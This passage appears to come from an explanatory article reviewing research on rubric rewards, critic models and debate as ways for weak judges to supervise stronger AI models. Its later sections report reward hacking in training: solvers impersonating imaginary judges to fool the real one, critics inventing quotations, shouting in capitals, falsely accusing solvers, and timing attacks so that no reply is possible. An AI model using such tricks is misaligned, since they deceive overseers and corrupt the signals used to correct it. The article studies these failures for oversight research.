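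The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 50.0 for the best earlier open model. Most of that lead did not come from the evolving criteria. The model already scored 53.9 after learning to imitate GPT-5's research, and training without the evolving criteria lowered the average by at most 2 points, although the gap was widening. Another run was more encouraging for weak judges. Qwen3-8B, the developers' starting model, both wrote and applied the criteria, and after 1,000 steps the trained model averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT-4.1 and its smaller version did this work.

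Keeping the criteria with the most varied scores is efficient, but it can discard important ones. If every plan in a group adjusts for hours of study, a new criterion against that adjustment gives them all the same score, and the method discards it. The first plan to avoid the mistake may then get no credit for avoiding it.

New criteria can also contradict old ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the *DR Tulu* method to short answers about people's behaviour. One video clip contained no joke, but the original criteria assumed that it did. The rubric writer added two criteria that rewarded arguing for "not humour", then added the same two again as penalties. The pairs cancelled out, and answers that partly met the original, mistaken criteria scored highest. The method keeps criteria whose scores vary, which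 protects useful criteria but also kept these.

Other researchers change the rubric more cautiously. *RARE* (2026) replaces only the criteria that no longer separate the answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts revising only when scores stay saturated, and returns to training the policy when the revisions stop helping. It outperformed the strongest fixed-schedule method on all eight tasks tested. As *EvoRS* (2026) notes, methods that update criteria generally don't change the rule for combining them, so the trade-offs that Pan and colleagues describe remain.

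A developer can also train the rubric writer and still fix each rubric before the answers are seen. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Rubric-ARM. One 8-billion-parameter model writes a rubric from the question alone, and another, the judge, uses it to choose between two answers. Both are rewarded when the choice matches a recorded preference. The two models train in turns, and the judge goes first because an erratic judge gives the writer a noisy training signal. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% accuracy on tests of judges, compared with 70.1% for an earlier system that trained the two parts separately. Its average was 72.4% when the writer trained first.

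In one test, a user asked whether a thumb war is violent. One rival judge preferred an answer about armed conflict, and another couldn't decide. Rubric-ARM's first criterion required the answer to address thumb wars, which ruled out the one about armed conflict. The rubric writer had learned to anticipate a mistake without seeing it. But it learns from recorded preferences, so if the people or models that supplied them favored plans that adjust for hours of study, it will learn to require that adjustment.

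Changing the criteria during training makes progress harder to track, because scores from step 100 and step 500 measure different things. A developer can let the training criteria change and still measure progress against a separate, fixed rubric. Rezaei and colleagues did this with human-written criteria for expert questions, and the policy scored 41.5% with their method and 39.2% without it.

### One check in place of many

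Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLAC*, go further and choose a criterion separately for each answer. A critic reads the answer and names one criterion the answer probably fails, such as the accuracy of a biographical fact that looks wrong. An external validator then checks the answer against that criterion. If the answer fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed.

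The method treats an answer as correct only if it meets every relevant criterion. Let R be 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one that it fails. Then:

all criteria met = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ = the smallest of R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ

A single score of zero makes both the product and the minimum of the scores zero. An answer therefore meets all its criteria if and only if it meets the one on which it does worst, so a critic that always found that criterion would make the other checks unnecessary. The policy learns to raise the chance that its answer passes the critic's check, while the critic learns to lower it.

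Real critics miss some errors, but even a mediocre one is much better than checking at random. Suppose an answer contains one false fact among 30 and the validator makes no mistakes. Checking one fact at random would pass the answer 97% of the time, so J, the gap between the pass rates of right and wrong answers, would be 0.03. A critic that finds the false fact half the time raises J to 0.5, and the validator still checks only one fact.

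The minimum also removes the need for weights. The answer recommending 500 mEq of bicarbonate scored 0.81 under the weighted sum, but under the minimum the wrong dose alone reduces its score to 0. The minimum suits tasks in which every criterion is a requirement. In the campus example, A and B would both get 0, and only an answer such as "Walking is free, but take the bus" would pass. If the policy never wrote such an answer, it would have nothing to learn from.

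Wu and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, with FActScore as the validator. FActScore used Wikipedia to check the facts the critic chose, while the main rival method, FactTune-FS, checked every fact. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter policy that wrote eight sentences per person.

| Method | Factual precision | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Checks during training |
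|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.653 | 22.5 | 12.0 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 0.867 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 0.889 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 76,800 |

The critic matched exhaustive checking with 5.7 times fewer checks. I put less weight on the small lead in precision, because the test covered 50 people and the policy trained with RLAC also stated slightly fewer correct facts.

For code, the critic proposed a test case and the validator ran it. Across nine benchmark scores, one 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.8 before training, 52.3 after training with a method that ran all the available tests, and 53.2 after training with RLAC. A second model averaged 55.1, 55.9 and 56.6, respectively. These gains are small, but RLAC used 192,000 test runs, while the other method used about 7.86 million.

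The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic in the coding experiment, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, because the policy had learned what the critic tested for. With a frozen critic, a smaller policy's biographies reached a precision of 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 it achieved with a critic that kept learning, but it did so by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6.

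Choosing a different criterion for each answer gives up the equal treatment that a fixed rubric offers. If two biographies contain the same false date, one may pass because the critic criticized something else. A developer can audit each ruling but has no list of criteria to audit beforehand.

### What the external validator contributes

The critic's objections are only as useful as the validator's rulings on them. When Wu and colleagues replaced those rulings with random ones, precision fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. Systematic errors could be harder to notice than random ones. The critic is also rewarded when the validator wrongly rejects a true statement, so training can teach it to exploit the validator's mistakes. The biography experiment couldn't reveal this because FActScore supplied both the training signal and the final scores.

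For the tutoring plan, the critic might propose that the plan must not adjust for anything the programme changes. Neither Wikipedia nor a test run can settle that. A statistician could, and would only have to consider that one point rather than the whole plan. But at five minutes each, 76,800 checks would take 6,400 hours.

Ong and colleagues used a model as the validator. Their tasks were to infer people's intentions, feelings and humour from video clips, and to respect preferences that users had expressed in conversation. The policy, critic and validator were all copies of Qwen3.5-9B, and the validator stayed frozen. The critic quoted the part of the answer it objected to and stated the claim made there. After a check that the answer made that claim, the validator compared the claim with the clip or conversation. It was not shown the full answer or any sign that a critic had chosen the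 claim.

| Source of the reward | Intentions | Feelings | Humour | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 44.7 |
| Frozen model judges the answer directly | 57.3 | 67.4 | 60.4 | 46.7 |
| Fixed rubric | 55.6 | 65.0 | 64.7 | 56.5 |
| Evolving rubric | 56.3 | 65.2 | 64.5 | 56.1 |
| Critic, with the frozen model as validator | 56.8 | 67.2 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| Comparative tests | 58.5 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 75.4 |

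The critic improved results on three tasks and made them worse on humour. On intentions and feelings, it did no better than having the frozen model judge whole answers. On preferences, it did much better than whole-answer judging, but a fixed rubric did at least as well as the critic. The experiment doesn't isolate the harm from losing an external validator, because these tasks have none to compare with. Ong and colleagues also trained the critic on fewer examples than the original method used, to limit computing costs.

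The last row is their own method, which likewise chooses its criteria after seeing the answers. If one answer takes "Nice job" as praise and another as sarcasm, the frozen model writes tests that would favour one reading, such as whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. It then checks each test against the clip without seeing the answers. Each answer's score is:

score = (share of tests for it that hold) − (share of tests against it that hold)

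The answer with the highest score earns the reward. On preferences, a run that kept writing new tests reached 77.8%, while one that kept its original tests reached 46.6%. On feelings, where the policy chooses from a few fixed labels, the figures were 71.7% and 69.4%. This is weaker evidence against fixed rubrics than it looks, because the original tests compared answers that the policy soon stopped giving. The fixed rubric in the table didn't depend on particular answers, and it scored 56.5% on preferences.

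Combining several tests makes up for some bad ones. When 20–40% of the tests pointed to the wrong answer, the combined verdict on humour was still right 86% of the time, but it became much less reliable when about half of the tests pointed the wrong way. On these tasks, the model can also look for evidence in the clip or conversation. Ong and colleagues warn that rewards based on a model's own judgements can entrench its existing beliefs. If a frozen model treats adjusting for everything as a feature of careful studies, its tests would reward that, and most of them would favour the flawed tutoring plan.

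## Does a critic help a judge who cannot check the answer?

In *RLAC*, an external validator checked each objection the critic raised. Expert tasks usually have no such validator, so the judge has to decide whether an objection is right, and it may understand the objection no better than the answer.

Most early experiments limited the judge in a different way. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated hard questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The debaters, mostly from a university debate team, could show the judge short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. With GPT-4 as the debater, debate and consultancy did equally well. In 2024, Khan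 and colleagues did find that debate helped with model debaters, and Carro and colleagues note that making those debaters more persuasive increased the benefit.

These judges had the skill they needed but not the text, so they could understand the decisive sentence once a debater quoted it. By contrast, both judges of the tutoring plan can read all of it, but only one can see what is wrong with it.

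Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of questions, with models in every role. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, but it helped less than letting the judge read the article. When the judge could see everything, debate gave a weaker judge a small advantage over answering alone, or none.

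Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, so they also let the consultant choose its answer. Judges believed the consultant as readily when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. When an opponent was present, judges accepted far fewer of the wrong choices and slightly fewer of the right ones.

### Five critics and their judges

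Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further and let both debaters choose a side. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. Hidden tests or a hidden grid determined which solutions were correct. The judge saw the full problem and solution but couldn't run code.

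Because most solutions were right, a judge could reach a respectable accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong ones:

F1 for a class = 2 × (solutions correctly placed in it) ÷ (solutions placed in it + solutions that belong in it)

Suppose 61 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 61%. Its F1 score is 2 × 61 ÷ (100 + 61), or 0.76, for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.38.

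The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100. Most of the figures come from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about the experiments. The last column gives the critics' own scores, calculated from the error rates in the paper.

| Critic / judge | Judge sees only the solution | Consultancy | Critic's opening added | Full debate | Critic's own verdicts |
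|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 | 74 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 | 86 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 73 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three rows and made no detectable difference in the last two.

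Where debate helped, it mainly reduced false passes, which fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all solutions. False rejections changed by less than 3 points. The drop in false passes is larger as a share of wrong solutions. In the Qwen3.5-122B pair, false passes fell from 16.0% of all solutions in consultancy to 8.7% in debate. Only about 26% of the solutions were wrong, so the judge passed about 61% of the wrong solutions in consultancy and 33% in debate. J, the pass rate for right answers minus the pass rate for wrong answers, rose from about 0.34 to 0.62.

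Some of that pair's gain came from a poor baseline. The judge's original instructions told it to distrust the proposer's defence and to find a failing example before rejecting a solution. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, the judge's consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 77.4, while its debate score rose only from 83.3 to 84.7. This cut the gain to 7.3 points, which they treat as the more reliable estimate.

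They also replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with a model as large as the critic. Consultancy improved to 80.5, while debate stayed at about 84. The debate score stayed between 83.3 and 84.7 whichever judge and instructions they used, close to the critic's own 86. The critic seems to determine how well the judge scores in debate, and a stronger judge needs it less. More text from the proposer's side doesn't have the same effect. Adding a second consultant with its own solution left this pair's score about the same and made the Qwen3-4B judge worse.

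Debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge. The post adds three pairs on mathematics, and debate beat consultancy on two. In one of these, the gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the solution, 68.2 after consultancy and 74.6 after debate. The critic offset the harm from the proposer's advocacy, but the judge did no better than it had with the solution alone.

### A better critic, and a judge that checks

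Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must classify solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of repeating it.

The table supports the first condition. In the top three rows, the critic's own verdicts score 12 to 20 points higher than the unaided judge's. In the bottom two, they score no higher than the judge's. Every critic in the study was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including the two that didn't help, so that advantage alone isn't enough to make a critic useful to the judge.

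A critic with a low overall score can still be useful. When gpt-oss-120B objected to a program, the program was wrong 83% of the time. The model scored low because it endorsed more than half of the wrong programs. Its objections could have helped the judge, unless the judge was already catching the same errors.

For the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' reasoning and record how often a correct verdict rested on the judge's own work, such as tracing the code or building a test case.

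| Critic / judge | Consultancy | Full debate | Critic's opening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The last two judges checked less once a critic was present, apparently because they relied on its opinion instead.

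Two transcripts show the difference. In one problem, a program must build a tree with a given number of nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a requested total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, because the top node's subtree contains all three nodes and each of the others contains at least itself. The program accepted impossible totals such as 3. Without a critic, the Qwen judge retraced the examples from the problem statement, found no mistake and passed the program. With the critic, which pointed out that the lower limit was wrong, the judge worked out the limit itself, tried a request for 3 and rejected the program.

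In the other transcript, the critic objected that a program fails when its input is 0. The program should print 1 but prints 4. The gpt-oss judge replied that the program has a special rule for 0 and prints 1, but there is no such rule. The judge passed the program with 99% confidence, although it could have confirmed the objection by reading the program's three lines.

The high checking rates in the top rows may overstate how independent those judges were. According to the post, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Problems that defeat the critic are presumably harder, which would explain some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably just accepting the critic's verdict, even though their review found that it did its own work in 98% of its correct verdicts.

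Both observations can be true if the judge checks carefully but only checks what someone has pointed out. On the puzzles, at least 89% of false passes came from judges that accepted the proposer's rule and tested the solution against it. A critic is most useful when it offers a different rule to test. It can't do this when it makes the same mistake as the proposer, and the Opus critic endorsed about half of the wrong solutions.

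The two conditions are only a plausible hypothesis, because the experiment covered just five pairs. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. No person checked the reviewer's labels. Each critic also came from the same developer as its judge, which makes the two more likely to miss the same errors.

### Sincere critics and assigned opponents

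A commenter on LessWrong objected that the protocol isn't adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The critic can agree with the solution, so nobody has to attack a correct solution or defend a false one. The commenter argued that research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case, because otherwise it only compares ways of assisting a grader.

Elasky and colleagues accept the description and call their protocol collaborative. They chose it to make the comparison with consultancy fair. They plan to train models on this version and on one in which only one side can win. In the collaborative version, the models would get opposite rewards when they disagree. They would get nothing for agreeing on a right solution, and both would lose for agreeing on a wrong one.

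The objection seems right about what the results can support. They measure how much a sincere second opinion helps a weak judge. They don't show that the judge will pick the true answer when a capable model argues against it, which is what Irving and colleagues hoped. A developer who wants better grades today may care only about whether the second opinion helps, but has to consider how the judge handles misleading arguments once the judge's verdicts are used to train the critic.

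The same commenter suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, because a judge who approves fewer solutions scores higher on it even when guessing. This effect accounts for only about 1 of the 14 points for the Qwen3.5-122B pair, where random judges with the observed approval rates would score 49.8 in debate and 48.7 in consultancy. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairs.

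### Rebuttals added nothing

After the critic's opening, the proposer and the critic each replied to the other, but these replies made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. In the weakest pair, the replies changed 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, without improving macro-F1. A full debate between the Gemini models cost about $0.49 per puzzle, compared with $0.13 for the critic's opening alone.

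This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which later rounds narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it. But disputes over programming errors often need no narrowing, because the critic can name a failing input in its first message. These models also had no training in debate. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that the number of turns had little effect.

The human debates suggest the number of rounds can matter when evidence comes out gradually. Michael and colleagues found that in 33% of the judges' mistakes, the judge had stopped after a single round or just after changing sides, before the debaters could answer the judge's final reasoning. For short technical tasks, one independent critique is probably the better use of money. The experiments don't show how many rounds a long treatment plan would need.

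### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct what a judge already believes. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. For each of 100 narrower questions, they wrote one true statement and one false one. For example, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded early research into them and then lost interest. (It banned them.)

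Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three turns of up to 100 words. Unlike Elasky and colleagues' critics, they could not choose a side. The judge picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The study collected 507 human judgements under five arrangements, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy.

In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This contrast is less clear than it looks because the debate group started 10 points lower, below the 50% expected from guessing. A group that starts that low by bad luck would tend to improve on a second guess. In another condition, people read a debate about one question and then answered a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which Carro and colleagues couldn't distinguish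 from guessing.

Pooling judgements helped more. Weighting several people's answers by their confidence raised the groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise it further.

The model judges had no such pattern. The table shows those that judged without an assigned belief, alongside the people in the basic condition.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
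|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgements, with weaker models, which do not. Carro and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation: most of the models already had the relevant knowledge, so a debate could add little and could lead them to abandon a correct answer. The people lacked that knowledge, and even after the debate they were right less often than every model except Gemma.

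Gemma's result is the most worrying for the use of weak judges. Its accuracy was 72% on its own, but fell to chance when two fluent advocates argued opposing answers.

People can also respond to the wrong features of a debate. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, jargon and padding swayed verdicts. Only 30% of people noticed which side was using such tricks, and those who did were less likely to side with it. Accuracy also varied with speaking order, from 63% when the side with the true answer spoke first to 41% when it spoke second.

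Judges whose written explanations referred to physical evidence in the fictional mysteries were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, and more careful readers may both cite evidence and judge well. But the result fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that judges benefit when they test something specific.

### Settling the dispute before it reaches the judge

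If weak judges are bad at deciding between debaters, the debaters could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 graduate-level multiple-choice questions that two strong models had answered differently, one of them correctly. In each of up to five turns, both models identify the point on which their disagreement depends, then keep their answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

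| What the judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A discussion aimed at agreement | 62.1% |

The discussion helped the weakest judges most. With one pair of consultants, Gemma-3-4B scored 74.3% on science questions after the discussion and 46.8% after debate, which is no better than tossing a coin between the two answers. Stronger judges scored about 3 points higher after debate than after the discussion.

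However, the judge contributed almost nothing to these results. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their agreed answer 605 times out of 607, whether or not it was right. Before any discussion, the better of the two models was right on 64.6% of the questions on average, so always copying that model's first answer would have done slightly better than the protocol. The method protects a weak judge from being confused by a debate it can't follow, but it does so by letting the two models decide. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest and acknowledge that the models could agree on something false.

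### When an objection is evidence

A judge can learn from an objection in two ways. One is from the fact that the critic objected at all, which takes no understanding of the subject. How much this reveals depends on a ratio:

strength of an objection = (share of wrong answers the critic objects to) ÷ (share of right answers the critic objects to)

We can work this out for the critics in Elasky and colleagues' paper using the error rates it reports. The last column assumes that a quarter of all answers are wrong.

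| Critic | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Strength | Chance the answer is wrong, given an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73% | 5% | about 15 | about 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 63% | 16% | about 4 | about 57% |
| An opponent assigned to object | 100% | 100% | 1 | 25% |

A judge who knew nothing about programming would be right to believe the first critic and be much more cautious with the second. But someone has to measure these rates on answers already known to be right or wrong, as Elasky and colleagues recommend before using a critic. For treatment recommendations, that means paying experts to mark a sample. The rates also hold only while the critic objects sincerely. If training rewards it for winning, it may start objecting to everything, and the fact that it objected would then no longer help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

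The other way is to check what the objection says. This can work even against an assigned opponent, but only if the judge can find something that would be different if the objection were false. The objection to the tree program can be checked this way, because anyone can draw three nodes and count. On another problem, the same critic traced a correct program step by step, left out one subtraction and said the output was wrong. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated its trace. A judge can't tell this objection from a good one without redoing the trace.

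The objection about hours of study passes the same test, because a judge who doesn't know statistics can still look at the homework the programme sets. The mistaken objection about pupils' earlier marks fails the test, because its arithmetic is also correct and the judge must take one side's word about the objection unless a debater can demonstrate what random assignment does.

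## Does debate hold up when models are trained on it?

The critics in these experiments hadn't been trained to win, although Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. An early training experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a tempting wrong one. Training the debaters to win made the judge more accurate, but the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to answer better, because the debaters didn't choose their answers.

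Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Kenton also led the 2024 comparison of debate with consultancy, which involved no training.

In the new experiment, one model learns two roles. As the solver, it writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem. As the critic, it writes a short critique of a solution. It can reason privately before writing in either role. A weaker, frozen judge sees only the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is right. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor and the critic's is the remainder, so six votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

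Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two alternatives. In the baseline, the same judge voted on the solution without a critic. In the other, a program rewarded the solver for matching the known answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. The baseline judge judged the final answer without a rubric for the problem, so the study doesn't show whether debate resists hacking better than rubric grading does.

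The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems when it tried them itself, so it was in a much better position than the tutoring judge. The solver started slightly below 66.7% and soon passed it.

### A measure of the judge's verdicts

Kenton and colleagues treat a decline in the judge's performance during training as the sign of reward hacking. Plain accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything, so they use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

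MCC = (right passed × wrong rejected − wrong passed × right rejected) ÷ √(all passed × all rejected × all right × all wrong)

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table shows invented verdicts on 100 answers, 70 of which are correct.

| Judge | Right, passed | Right, rejected | Wrong, passed | Wrong, rejected | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
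| Before training | 63 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 81% | 0.53 |
| Fooled by the solver | 69 | 1 | 27 | 3 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the critic | 14 | 56 | 1 | 29 | 43% | 0.21 |

The judge that the solver fooled is still 72% accurate, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) shows that its verdicts are now only weakly related to whether answers are right. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject good answers.

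### Rewards rose while answers got worse

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. The solver's accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

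Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, a gain of only 2 points. It matters more that accuracy held up during training, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training the baseline.

One of the baseline's transcripts shows how it went wrong. In the problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch, so it counted only the possible sets of remaining letters from 1 to 7 and answered 2⁷ = 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 could arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch.

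The solution then included approving remarks from an imaginary critic ("Bob can't find flaws") and an imaginary judge. The real judge repeated the argument and passed it. By 30% of the way through training, the solver was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions, rising to almost all of them by 60%. Over the same training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

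With a real critic, the solver still took shortcuts, but it didn't develop these tricks. In one debate, it had to find the smallest value of an expression. It derived a lower bound for a quantity in the problem and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic, which was limited to 100 words, objected that this was impossible because an equation that needed three positive solutions would then have only one. The judge checked the claim and rejected the answer.

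Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks spread easily because they transfer between problems better than mathematics does. A phrase that fools the judge on one problem will probably fool it on the next, while a counting technique helps with only some problems. Consistent with this explanation, solvers trained on the judge's votes received nearly as much reward on new problems as on training problems, but the solver trained on known answers did noticeably worse on new ones. Training on a fifth of the problems widened the gap between training and new problems a lot for known answers and only a little for the judge's votes.

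Two simpler changes to the baseline did worse than leaving it alone. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the solver hacked the judge faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and fell faster, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics. The second result is discouraging for decomposition, although the judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution and didn't have to check each step.

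### How much of the benefit comes from debate

The evidence that debate prevents hacking is good but not conclusive. Kenton and colleagues pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs but had only one run with known answers. They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent.

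A larger concern is that the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, to keep the two-player training stable, and spent only half of each batch on the solver. Both differences would slow the solver's learning, including how quickly it learns to cheat. The paper doesn't report a baseline with the lower learning rate, so slower learning may explain part of the difference.

Another test suggests that it doesn't explain everything. Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from slightly earlier and later points in training to see whether the later versions won more often. Both roles improved early on, but neither improved consistently after about 40% of the run. The debate therefore seems to have stabilized, and was probably not just moving more slowly towards the same collapse.

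### Critics learned to exploit the judge

In preliminary runs, the judge favoured long critiques, so the critic's messages grew longer and longer until it won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for any excess. Training was stable with all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

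Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. A word limit is a crude restriction because it also shortens honest critiques. A critique of the mistake about hours of study easily fits into 150 words, but an objection based on how three drugs in a treatment plan interact might not.

Even with the limit, the critic learned to attack almost every solution. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was right. Instructing it to argue against every solution led to the same behaviour. Some late critiques pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether numbers had to be real, and seldom won a majority of the votes.

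The judge therefore had to assess the content of each objection, and often could. When a critic claimed that a correct solution about a geometric sequence was self-contradictory, the judge redid the algebra and passed the solution.

To create a judge that couldn't do this work, Kenton and colleagues stopped it from reasoning before it voted and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic responded by inventing quotations, writing in capitals and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. These bluffs easily swayed the judge. Its MCC held up much less well than the standard judge's, but better than it did without a critic.

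Letting the solver reply helped this weakened judge. With a rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate as it was under the standard judge without one. The solver also used capitals and accused the critic in its rebuttals, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. A rebuttal gave no advantage with the standard judge, and Elasky and colleagues found much the same without training.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic using the known answers, which gave it an incentive to be honest. The critic became good at classifying solutions as right or wrong when that was its only task, but it improved slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or its verdicts may have been too hard to change.

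Training overrode some bad instructions. A solver told to give convincing wrong answers obeyed at first, sometimes revealing the instruction in its answer ("Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"). It then learned to solve the problems correctly, apparently because this was an easier way to win, and reached a similar peak accuracy. But a critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, presumably because the judge kept believing them. Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a mild test, and a model may find it harder to abandon a harmful goal it acquired during training.

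### Can the solver improve when the critic lies?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't object to a dishonest critic in principle. Since the developer keeps only the solver's first answer, the critic's job is to push the solver toward answers that withstand attack. They compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue a case regardless of its merits. They also admit that the critic's shouting doesn't inspire confidence.

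In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to call correct solutions wrong and the judge rejected more of them. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solver, then attacked it in the final message, when the solver could no longer reply.

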